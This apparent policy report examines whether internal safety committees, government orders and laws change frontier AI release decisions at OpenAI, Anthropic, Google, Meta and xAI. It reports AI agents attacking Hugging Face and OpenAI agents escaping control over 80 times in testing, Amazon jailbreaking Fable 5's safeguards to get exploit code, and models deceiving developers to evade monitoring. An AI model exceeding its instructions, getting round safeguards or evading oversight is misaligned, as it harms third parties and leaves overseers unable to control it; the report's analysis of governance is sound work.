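A lawsuit is unlikely to stop a launch planned for the following day, but California's investigation had begun in September, so OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny both when it withheld one Astra update, GPT-6.1, and when it released the next, GPT-6.2. The simplest explanation for the different decisions is that GPT-6.2 did better in the tests that GPT-6.1 had failed. If so, test results affected OpenAI's decisions regardless of who was enforcing the standard.

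GPT-6 Cyber is weaker evidence on whether safety vetoes change release decisions. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI introduced the model for security work on 5 November and opened it to customers of a programme called Daybreak Red after it had found 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI may have planned a specialist tool for a few vetted customers from the start, in which case the limited release was not a restriction.

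### What the committee's chair has said

In November 2025, Kolter said that the SSC could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. He doesn't seem to have answered the question since, even after OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

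Kolter's word "request" is mild for a power to halt releases, though he may have been speaking loosely. He also said that the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed authority the committee already had. By his account, then, the committee was not much weaker in April 2025, which makes that month's launches a fairer test of its influence.

The chair's refusal to answer doesn't mean the committee has done nothing, because a chair who keeps proceedings confidential would refuse whether or not the committee had stopped any releases.

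The silence around GPT-6.1 Astra is a little more informative, because other people could have disclosed an intervention by the committee. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability that the committee caused that decision, and assumes a 20% chance that an intervention would have become public. Having heard nothing, the reader should lower the probability that the committee caused the decision to about 44%. If the chance of an intervention becoming public were 50%, that probability should fall to about 33%.

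The second assumption, that OpenAI would have publicized a delay, is reasonable. Critics were attacking the company for weak oversight, and it would have gained by showing that its committee worked. But executives don't like to announce that directors restrained them, and a committee that wants candid briefings has reason not to embarrass them. Even if OpenAI would have publicized a delay, the lack of an announcement doesn't settle whether the committee's power changed its release decisions.

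Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that OpenAI's commitments could prove very important if board members took them seriously, or could turn out to be "words on paper". He said nobody yet knew which, and outsiders still don't know after a year of major release decisions.

### Did the committee matter unseen?

Those who think the SSC's power influenced the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra can point to what executives had reason to expect in September 2026. OpenAI's own researchers objected to the model, and the SSC, which Christiano had just joined, could halt the launch for reasons outside the framework. A formal refusal would have been more humiliating than a voluntary withdrawal, particularly with two attorneys general watching. Sensible executives would have withdrawn the model before the committee could refuse it, and the public record would look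 the same as it does now.

The nature of the fault supports this argument somewhat, because Jain named no capability threshold. The Preparedness Framework therefore doesn't explain the decision. The committee's expected reaction might explain it, and so might OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches over bad behaviour.

The earlier releases weaken the argument that executives hold back because they fear the committee. Executives went ahead with the GPT-4o update even though testers also had doubts then and the committee, by Kolter's account, had much the same authority. They also held back when the committee had little or no power, as with the training pauses and the voice feature of 2024.

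Management also had ordinary business reasons to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. A carmaker that had just paid for one accident would have its own reasons to recall the next model, even if nobody could force it to. In September 2026, another agent exceeding its instructions could have exposed an AI company to lawsuits, lost customers and harsher regulation.

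Robinson's account makes it harder to believe that OpenAI's management is naturally cautious. He worked there for three and a half years, a period that covers the SSC's whole existence, and wrote in the Atlantic in October that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* summarises his complaint as being that the company fixes problems only once they emerge. California makes a similar allegation about OpenAI's culture, but no court has tested it. If Robinson is right, it took the shock of the Hugging Face breach to make executives slow down. His account also reflects badly on the committee, because the rush evidently continued after it gained the power to delay releases.

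The breach and the models' growing capability therefore probably explain most of the change in 2026, and the government was probably the deciding factor for GPT-5.6. The SSC's power may have tipped the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, which the written thresholds didn't settle, but the case for that rests on timing and on what executives might have feared. The committee's authority evidently wasn't enough to change the outcome of the April 2025 launches.

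### Records that would settle the question

For GPT-6.1 Astra, the most useful records would be dated launch plans, the SSC's minutes and the messages in which executives discussed whether to go ahead. Suppose the executives cancelled the launch and the committee heard about the cancellation two days later. The committee could then have influenced the decision only if the executives had expected it to object. A message from before the cancellation in which an executive wrote that Kolter would never accept the model would be good evidence that they had. If instead the minutes showed that the committee objected before the cancellation, while staff were still preparing an October launch, the committee would probably have caused the change.

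Comparing drafts of the release plan for GPT-6 Astra would help show whether the safety committee's power to delay releases affected the launch. If an early draft offered the advanced cyber functions to all customers, and a later one narrowed access after the committee objected, its power mattered. If the first draft already limited those functions to a few testers, it probably didn't. The recommendations of OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group would help show whether staff proposed the limits, and correspondence with officials would show how far the government influenced the launches of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6.

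The safety committee's agendas might be enough to show whether anyone told its members about GPT-4.1 or the GPT-4o update before they launched in April 2025.

California might obtain some of these documents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the company and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants, and the SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board. But the complaint centres on how OpenAI tested its models, and a court may see no reason to order OpenAI to release minutes about launches. According to The Vanguard USA, the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

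The outside assessors who joined OpenAI's safety work in November are unlikely to learn what executives expected the safety committee to do. Sydney Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that none of them can read the company's internal messages. Those expectations may become public only if a lawyer questions the executives under oath, which is how the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo's review came out.

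## Releases held back, restricted or rushed at Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model from the public, although its safety policy didn't require this. Nine weeks later it began selling a similarly capable model to the public, and three days after that it switched that model off in response to a US government order. In 2025 Google and xAI each launched a leading model before publishing a report on its safety. Meta's chief executive says his company delayed a model in 2026. No known account of these decisions describes an internal safety body stopping or delaying a release.

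The four companies differ in the safety roles they describe in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, against a median of 18%. It was the only developer to describe in detail an executive responsible for the risks its framework covers, a criterion on which Google, Meta and xAI scored zero. The frameworks generally did not make clear who had the final decision or a right of veto. The scores measure written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may differ.

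If written powers influence releases, Anthropic should release its models more cautiously than the other three companies. It did restrict its models in 2026, but it gave those powers little credit when it explained why.

### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Attackers could use this ability as readily as defenders, so on 7 April 2026 Anthropic offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

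Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview that the decision to restrict the model's release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Its assessment under that policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Hacking, the main reason for the restriction, wasn't among the listed risks. An officer enforcing only the policy would have had no obvious grounds for refusing a general release.

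Staff documented what the model could do, asked colleagues for comments and passed the material to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the "ultimate determination" of how the model changed Anthropic's latest assessment of risk. Choosing who may use the model is a separate decision, and Anthropic says only that "we" made it. Its description of the release process mentions neither the board nor the Long-Term Benefit Trust. There is no public sign that the trust has used its power to elect directors to influence any release.

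Anthropic's executives most likely chose the restriction themselves. If so, a company can hold back a valuable model without anyone vetoing its release, and executive discretion is a serious alternative explanation whenever a developer with a veto does the same. The episode is much weaker evidence that vetoes are unnecessary, because a director or the officer may have objected in private, and executives who restrict one model may not restrict the next if a competitor is closer.

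Anthropic also had commercial reasons to restrict access to the model. Mythos Preview cost customers more than twice as much as the model that replaced it, so it may have been expensive to run, and a general launch might have exceeded the company's computing capacity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suspects the motive was publicity. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he wrote that Anthropic "played the media like a fiddle" by calling a model too dangerous and then selling it with some guardrails added. Warning about a model's power does advertise it, but Anthropic later accepted safeguards that annoyed paying customers, which makes publicity a less likely explanation.

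Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. Before allowing widespread internal use, Anthropic had for the first time held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour, to check that it wouldn't damage the company's systems. The review could have blocked internal use, a stage that most release vetoes don't cover, though a day is short. Anthropic later admitted that it had found problems in its safety processes only after using the model internally, and that oversights discovered late had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do. Aghion and Tirole's theory would predict that reviewers with so little time would approve the model, although it may have deserved approval.

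### Fable 5 and the wish to launch quickly

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only Glasswing partners could use at first. Axios pointed out in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that in less than three months Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to launching publicly.

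The main change was in the safeguards. Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and a few other subjects. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In the month before launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

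In a paid contest, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat the classifiers without finding a "universal" jailbreak, meaning a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test, and Anthropic launched anyway. A committee with the power to delay might have asked for two more weeks of that test, since the institute's early progress suggested that it could succeed with more time. Anthropic answered that no developer can make jailbreaks impossible and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch.

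Anthropic said its priority was to "safely release Fable as soon as we could", even if the safeguards blocked many harmless requests. Commercial pressure therefore affected how Anthropic released the model as well as when. With more time, engineers could have built narrower filters that blocked fewer harmless requests from biologists. Filters that block too much can be as safe as precise ones, so the hurry is not in itself a sign of recklessness.

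Anthropic's change to its weapons threshold is more troubling. In April, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered any model that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams backed by experts to cause harm far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged then that this wording, read very literally, already covered Mythos Preview and many older models, and said it would probably revise it. By June, a model had to be able to replace the scarce human experts such a project needs. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 fell short of the new threshold but could, without safeguards, "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the April wording, that would have come close to admitting that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold.

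The judgment was close even under the new wording. In one exercise, biologists working with AI specialists had 16 hours to design a defence for rice against an invented crop disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists beat all three teams that included plant disease specialists, so access to Mythos 5 seemed to cancel the advantage of expertise in plant disease. Six teams are too few to establish that, but Anthropic called the result the strongest single signal that the model might be near the threshold.

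Anthropic had announced two months earlier that it intended to revise the wording, so it didn't devise the change to get Mythos 5 released. Crossing the threshold wouldn't automatically have stopped the launch either, because the policy lets Anthropic proceed if its protections keep the risk low. The company also restricted Fable 5's help with biology, even though it judged that the threshold hadn't been crossed. But an officer who wanted to object in June had weaker wording to cite than they would have had in April.

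In September Anthropic divided Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in the same way. The scale handles this pattern poorly because it measures changes from a developer's plan. If Anthropic now plans to release every powerful model as a public version with filters and a restricted version without them, its releases will count as unchanged, even though the public gets less than it would have under 2025 release practices.

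### The government's order against Fable 5

Three days after Fable 5 became available, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived by letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 pm, users had lost access to Fable 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

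Anthropic suspended the models for everyone, which the order didn't require, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. However, an Anthropic source said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the administration had demanded that the company take both models down within 90 minutes. In both accounts, the government caused the suspension, and Anthropic had little or no choice about how broadly it applied.

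The trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the flaws were simple and that weaker models could find them too. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it later tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders know much more about Anthropic's evidence than about the government's.

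Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 18 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed that the government had relaxed the controls.

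The government's order on Fable 5 is the clearest evidence so far that the power to stop a model can change what a developer does, because there is little doubt about what Anthropic would have done otherwise. It was selling Fable 5 on the afternoon of the order, said publicly that it disagreed, and restored service the day after the controls ended. No decision at OpenAI allows such a clear comparison. But the government had advantages that an internal committee lacks. It could punish disobedience under the law, and Anthropic could neither dismiss the officials concerned nor rewrite their rules.

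The order may have changed the release without making it much safer. If Anthropic's tests are right, the new classifier blocked something that customers could already get from other models, and flagged harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair statutory process. But it objected to recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak, saying that this standard would halt almost all new launches if officials applied it to everyone.

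The government seems to have reversed this launch over what Anthropic saw as a small fault, contrary to Aghion and Tirole's prediction about powers used after a launch. This is likely because Anthropic and its customers bore most of the losses. An internal committee would probably hesitate longer because it belongs to the company that loses the revenue.

Officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this didn't prevent the dispute. Afterwards, Anthropic promised to expand early access to its most capable models and their safeguards for designated government partners. If officials now raise objections early enough for the company to fix a model before launch, it will be harder to see how their power affects releases.

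### Late safety reports at Google and xAI

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, its name for a system card, about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the launch was "experimental" and that it had already tested the model for safety. In 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new public models. Because it had labelled the launch experimental, Google could argue that no report was due yet, even though anyone could try the model.

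OpenAI made a similar argument a few weeks later to justify releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. In both cases, the company that wanted to launch the model also chose how to label it, and the label determined what the company had to disclose. A safety officer or committee would help only if it had a say in that choice.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card. The day before, the existing version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, and the launch went ahead regardless. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the missing report. They work for competitors, but anyone could see that the document was missing. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

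Google and xAI may have run every test they thought necessary before launch and written up the results afterwards, so neither launch is known to have bypassed safety checks. But because the reports came late, outsiders couldn't challenge the testing when a challenge might have affected the launch. Anthropic, by contrast, published a detailed system card for Mythos Preview, a model most people couldn't use. Anthropic was more open, but this is limited evidence about whether anyone inside Google or xAI could have stopped a launch.

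### Zuckerberg's account of a delay at Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. If his account is accurate, Meta delayed the model even though it has no known independent body that could have ordered the delay. Zuckerberg also controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so a committee could block a launch he wanted only if he accepted its decision.

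He had a reason to mention the delay. Other leading executives had just called for the industry to slow down, and he implied that a general slowdown wasn't needed, an argument that is stronger if companies already hold back models that look unsafe. The claim may still be true, but without dated launch plans, outsiders can't tell a safety delay from an ordinary engineering delay, and a chief executive would naturally prefer the safety explanation.

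### The cases on one scale

| Release | Outcome | Who acted | Did a rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Restricted | Anthropic, without naming a person or body | Not Anthropic's scaling policy |
| Claude Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Extra safeguards, with some functions restricted | Anthropic | Apparently only in part |
| Claude Fable 5, three days later | Withdrawn for about 18 days, then extra safeguards | The US government | Yes, an export control order |
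| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | No known change; safety report about three weeks late | Google | No known change to explain |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | No known change; safety report six weeks late | xAI | No known change to explain |
| A Muse model, 2026 | Delayed, by Zuckerberg's account | Meta | Not known |

Release decisions varied more by year than by whether a developer had an internal safety veto. In 2025 Google, xAI and OpenAI all launched models without a safety report, although OpenAI had a committee that could delay releases. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and (if Zuckerberg is right) Meta all held something back, although OpenAI had a committee that could halt a launch and others had weaker powers or no known veto. By then models could find and exploit serious software flaws, and developers had more to fear from a bad release. This shared change in the technology explains the pattern better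 than differences in governance that existed in both years.

That conclusion rests on very few cases. KBC, the Kenyan broadcaster, called OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra a rare instance of a major developer pulling a release over safety, and named only Mythos and a 2019 OpenAI model as earlier examples. The table also includes only decisions that attracted attention. If Google privately cancelled a dangerous model in 2025, for example, the table would not include it.

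The companies also differ in ways unrelated to vetoes. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so they can withstand a delayed release more easily than Anthropic, which depends on selling access to its models. Anthropic's best model, Mythos Preview, was unusually good at hacking, so Anthropic had to decide whether to restrict such a model before some competitors faced the same decision. xAI might also have restricted Mythos Preview if xAI had built it.

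### Cautious companies choose stronger safeguards

Even with a hundred developers, simply comparing those with and without vetoes could mislead, because companies choose their own governance. Imagine ten developers that each build ten dangerous models. Five have cautious founders and hold back three models each, while the other five hold back one each. Suppose vetoes have no effect, but cautious founders like them, so four of the five cautious companies adopt a veto and only one of the other five does.

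The five companies with a veto then hold back 13 of their 50 dangerous models (26%), while the five without one hold back 7 of 50 (14%). A researcher comparing the two groups would conclude that a veto nearly doubles the chance that a company holds back a dangerous model, even though the veto's true effect is zero.

Anthropic's safety institutions and its decision on Mythos Preview could both stem from a motive that some of its founders brought with them, whether caution or publicity. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its GPT-2 language model and withheld the full version for nine months, citing possible misuse. Marcus notes that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, were among those who wrote the announcement. He presents this as evidence that the warnings about Mythos were an old routine. It also shows that some of the same people restricted a model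 years before they had a Responsible Scaling Officer or a Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Outsiders may insist on vetoes where they trust the executives least. OpenAI's safety committee, for example, got its firmest powers from two attorneys general. Companies with strong vetoes may then have worse records than others, and an effective veto could look useless. Nobody knows which bias is larger among the five developers, so the direction of the net bias is uncertain.

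Following one company over time avoids part of the problem, since its founders and culture change slowly. Anthropic weakened its written duty to pause in February 2026, then in April restricted Mythos Preview more severely than any earlier model. If that duty had been the main source of Anthropic's caution, one would expect looser restrictions after the change. But Mythos Preview was also a larger jump in ability than most of its predecessors, and Anthropic might have restricted so dangerous a model under either version of its policy. The new version would face a harder test if Anthropic developed a dangerous model while behind its competitors.

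## What happens to a developer that breaks its own safety rules

After the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, California sued OpenAI, accusing it of breaking its own safety policies. No court has ruled on the accusation. There is no public record of an authority fining a frontier developer for breaking its own safety rules, although California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that could lead to such a fine. California's law caps fines at $1 million per violation, which OpenAI earns in less than half an hour.

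### From the attack to the lawsuit

OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it days later, which means Hugging Face detected the breach before OpenAI's monitors or safety committee did. OpenAI then let in three outside researchers, two of them from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They initially had two days on site, later extended to six. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's.

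California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, four months after the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is OpenAI's own count of incidents, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks.

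According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tests models, and that its testing is a public nuisance. Neither claim is brought directly under the state's new AI safety law, though the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over conduct that another law forbids. OpenAI's published promises matter to the first claim because the state would have a weaker case that OpenAI misled the public if the company had never described its test environments as secure.

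The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, but could owe billions if it counted every customer who saw a misleading statement. California courts have accepted large counts before. Johnson & Johnson ended up owing $302 million for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh because the courts counted each misleading communication separately.

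Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A court order requiring safer test environments could matter more than the fines, since it could delay every later model that needed testing. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major developer has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

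California's suit is about testing, so it probably won't establish whether OpenAI released a model it should have held back. Florida's suit, by contrast, alleges that OpenAI knowingly released ChatGPT while suppressing internal safety warnings, and it names Sam Altman personally, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By mid-November at least eight states were suing over harms they attribute to ChatGPT. Ordinary consumer law can therefore penalise an unsafe release, but these suits came years after the launch and after the alleged harm.

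### State laws that enforce a developer's own policy

California's AI safety law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

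SB 53 doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model. Suppose two developers launch equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards. The first had promised in its framework to launch only if outside testers found the safeguards adequate, and the second had promised that its leadership would weigh the evidence. Only the first has clearly broken the law. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves "all final decisions" to leadership, so California would struggle to show that a launch violated the framework if the chief executive had reviewed the evidence and approved the launch.

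The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less. About eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but there is no evidence that the law caused this, and Anthropic had competitive reasons to drop it anyway.

The reporting duty also has gaps. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it is debatable whether OpenAI had to report it.

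New York came closer to penalising unsafe releases. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban, made the act similar to SB 53, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the state's attorney general will be able to sue them.

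Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could find a skipped review that doesn't appear in the developer's published reports. Until the audits begin, state officials depend mostly on what developers report and on employees who come forward.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that often criticises OpenAI, publicly accused the company of violating it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026 and treated it as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for any model at that level. OpenAI hadn't put those safeguards in place. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI broke its own rules and therefore the law.

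OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on long tasks. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy because it had no definitive test for it.

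OpenAI's reading is possible, but the company wrote the ambiguous sentence and could have clarified it before the launch. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A court might still hesitate to punish a company for choosing one of two plausible readings. The vague wording would then have protected OpenAI even if its critics had the better argument.

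The Midas Project couldn't take the dispute to court under SB 53. Bonta's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but wouldn't say whether it was investigating. There is no public sign that it acted on the allegation. If the office had sued and won on this one violation, OpenAI would have owed at most $1 million.

### Europe's larger fines

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties that don't depend on what a developer has promised. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaches these duties, intentionally or through negligence, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, run its own tests on a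 model, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to set limits on acceptable risk in advance and not to release a model that exceeds them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Developers propose their own limits under the code too, but the Commission can challenge them as inadequate. SB 53 doesn't give California's attorney general that power.

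OpenAI's chief financial officer put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. At $20 billion a year, a Californian fine of $1 million equals about 26 minutes of revenue, while a European fine of 3% of turnover equals $600 million, or 11 days. If a breach has a one in five chance of leading to the maximum fine, the expected fine is $200,000 in California and $120 million in Europe. Launching a leading model a week early could easily be worth more than $200,000. Only the European maximum rises with a developer's turnover.

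| Rule | Does it penalise an unsafe release? | Who can act | Largest penalty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if the release breaks the developer's own framework | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation | One public allegation; no known case |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in force |
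| EU AI Act | Yes, if the developer failed to assess or reduce systemic risk | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million; recall of the model | No known fine |
| California's consumer and nuisance law | Yes, if the developer misled or endangered the public | California's attorney general, among others | $2,500 per violation; court orders; loss of profits | Suit of November 2026, undecided |
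| White House Accord | No | Nobody, in court | None | OpenAI cited it when admitting assessors |

### The White House Accord and earlier promises

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A company that ignored its auditor would risk bad publicity and angering an administration that had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June. This informal penalty could therefore be larger than California's fine.

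OpenAI said that the outside assessors it admitted in November would support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Altman had promised to admit outside evaluators on 12 September, more than two weeks before the signing, so OpenAI would probably have admitted some without the accord.

Developers have a mixed record on earlier voluntary promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on their promises to the Biden administration, made from 2023 onward. They counted only what each company had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

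A company may score zero because it kept its security measures private, which companies have good reasons to do. A high score can also mislead, because a company gets credit for describing a test even if its staff rush it before a launch. OpenAI scored highest, yet California now accuses it of not following the safety policies it described. The study is good evidence about whether companies disclose what they promised to do, but it can't show whether the promises changed any release.

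### If OpenAI ignored its safety committee

OpenAI's agreements with Delaware and California, which let its Safety and Security Committee halt a release, have more legal force than the accord. OpenAI made its commitments to California in a memorandum of understanding with the state's Department of Justice, according to Cozen O'Connor's *CA And DE AGs Secure Safety And Oversight Commitments* (2025). When the reorganisation went through, Delaware's attorney general said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", as Not For Private Gain reports.

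If the committee ordered a halt in writing and the executives launched the model the next morning, either attorney general could ask a court to enforce the agreement and order OpenAI to withdraw the model. The evidence would be simple. An order could not recall a model that people had already downloaded, but OpenAI runs its main models on computers it controls, so it could still withdraw them after launch. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from its users within hours in June.

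A committee that approves a dangerous release is much harder to challenge. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the committee let a release go ahead for commercial reasons. But they would have to prove the members' motives, and a member who sincerely thought the launch served the mission would have a good defence. The agreements are therefore more useful for supporting a committee that refuses a launch than for correcting one that wrongly approves it.

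Either way, someone has to tell the attorneys general. Besides the quarterly meetings with executives, their staff can meet members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI could still launch several models between meetings. Neither attorney general is publicly known to have used the agreements to challenge a release.

### When directors are liable

Shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee a company, but Delaware's courts require evidence of bad faith, not just a bad decision. Shareholders must show that the directors either made no real effort to set up a system for monitoring a central risk or knew of warning signs and deliberately ignored them.

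In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss food safety, and managers hadn't told it about tests that found listeria. In *In re Boeing* (2021), the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim over two crashes of the 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and, according to the claim, treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement in the Boeing case. Both rulings came before trial, so neither court found the directors liable.

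OpenAI's directors are in a stronger position than Boeing's because they have a safety committee that receives briefings. The rulings give a board good reason to create such a committee and keep minutes, but they don't give the committee a reason to refuse anything in particular. Its members would be most exposed to liability if the minutes showed that they had heard about repeated losses of control and done nothing.

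SB 53 may make these suits a little easier to bring. Delaware courts are more willing to fault directors for ignoring a legal duty than for misjudging a business risk, and California law now requires a developer to follow its published framework. But shareholders profit from launches and would probably sue only after a disaster had reduced the value of their shares. OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the nonprofit, which has no shareholders, so the committee's members face more legal risk from the attorneys general.

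### What the outside assessors can find

All these penalties depend on someone detecting the breach. OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and set different terms for each.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports, after redactions |
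| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report it edits itself, after redactions, with no results on models that OpenAI uses only in-house |
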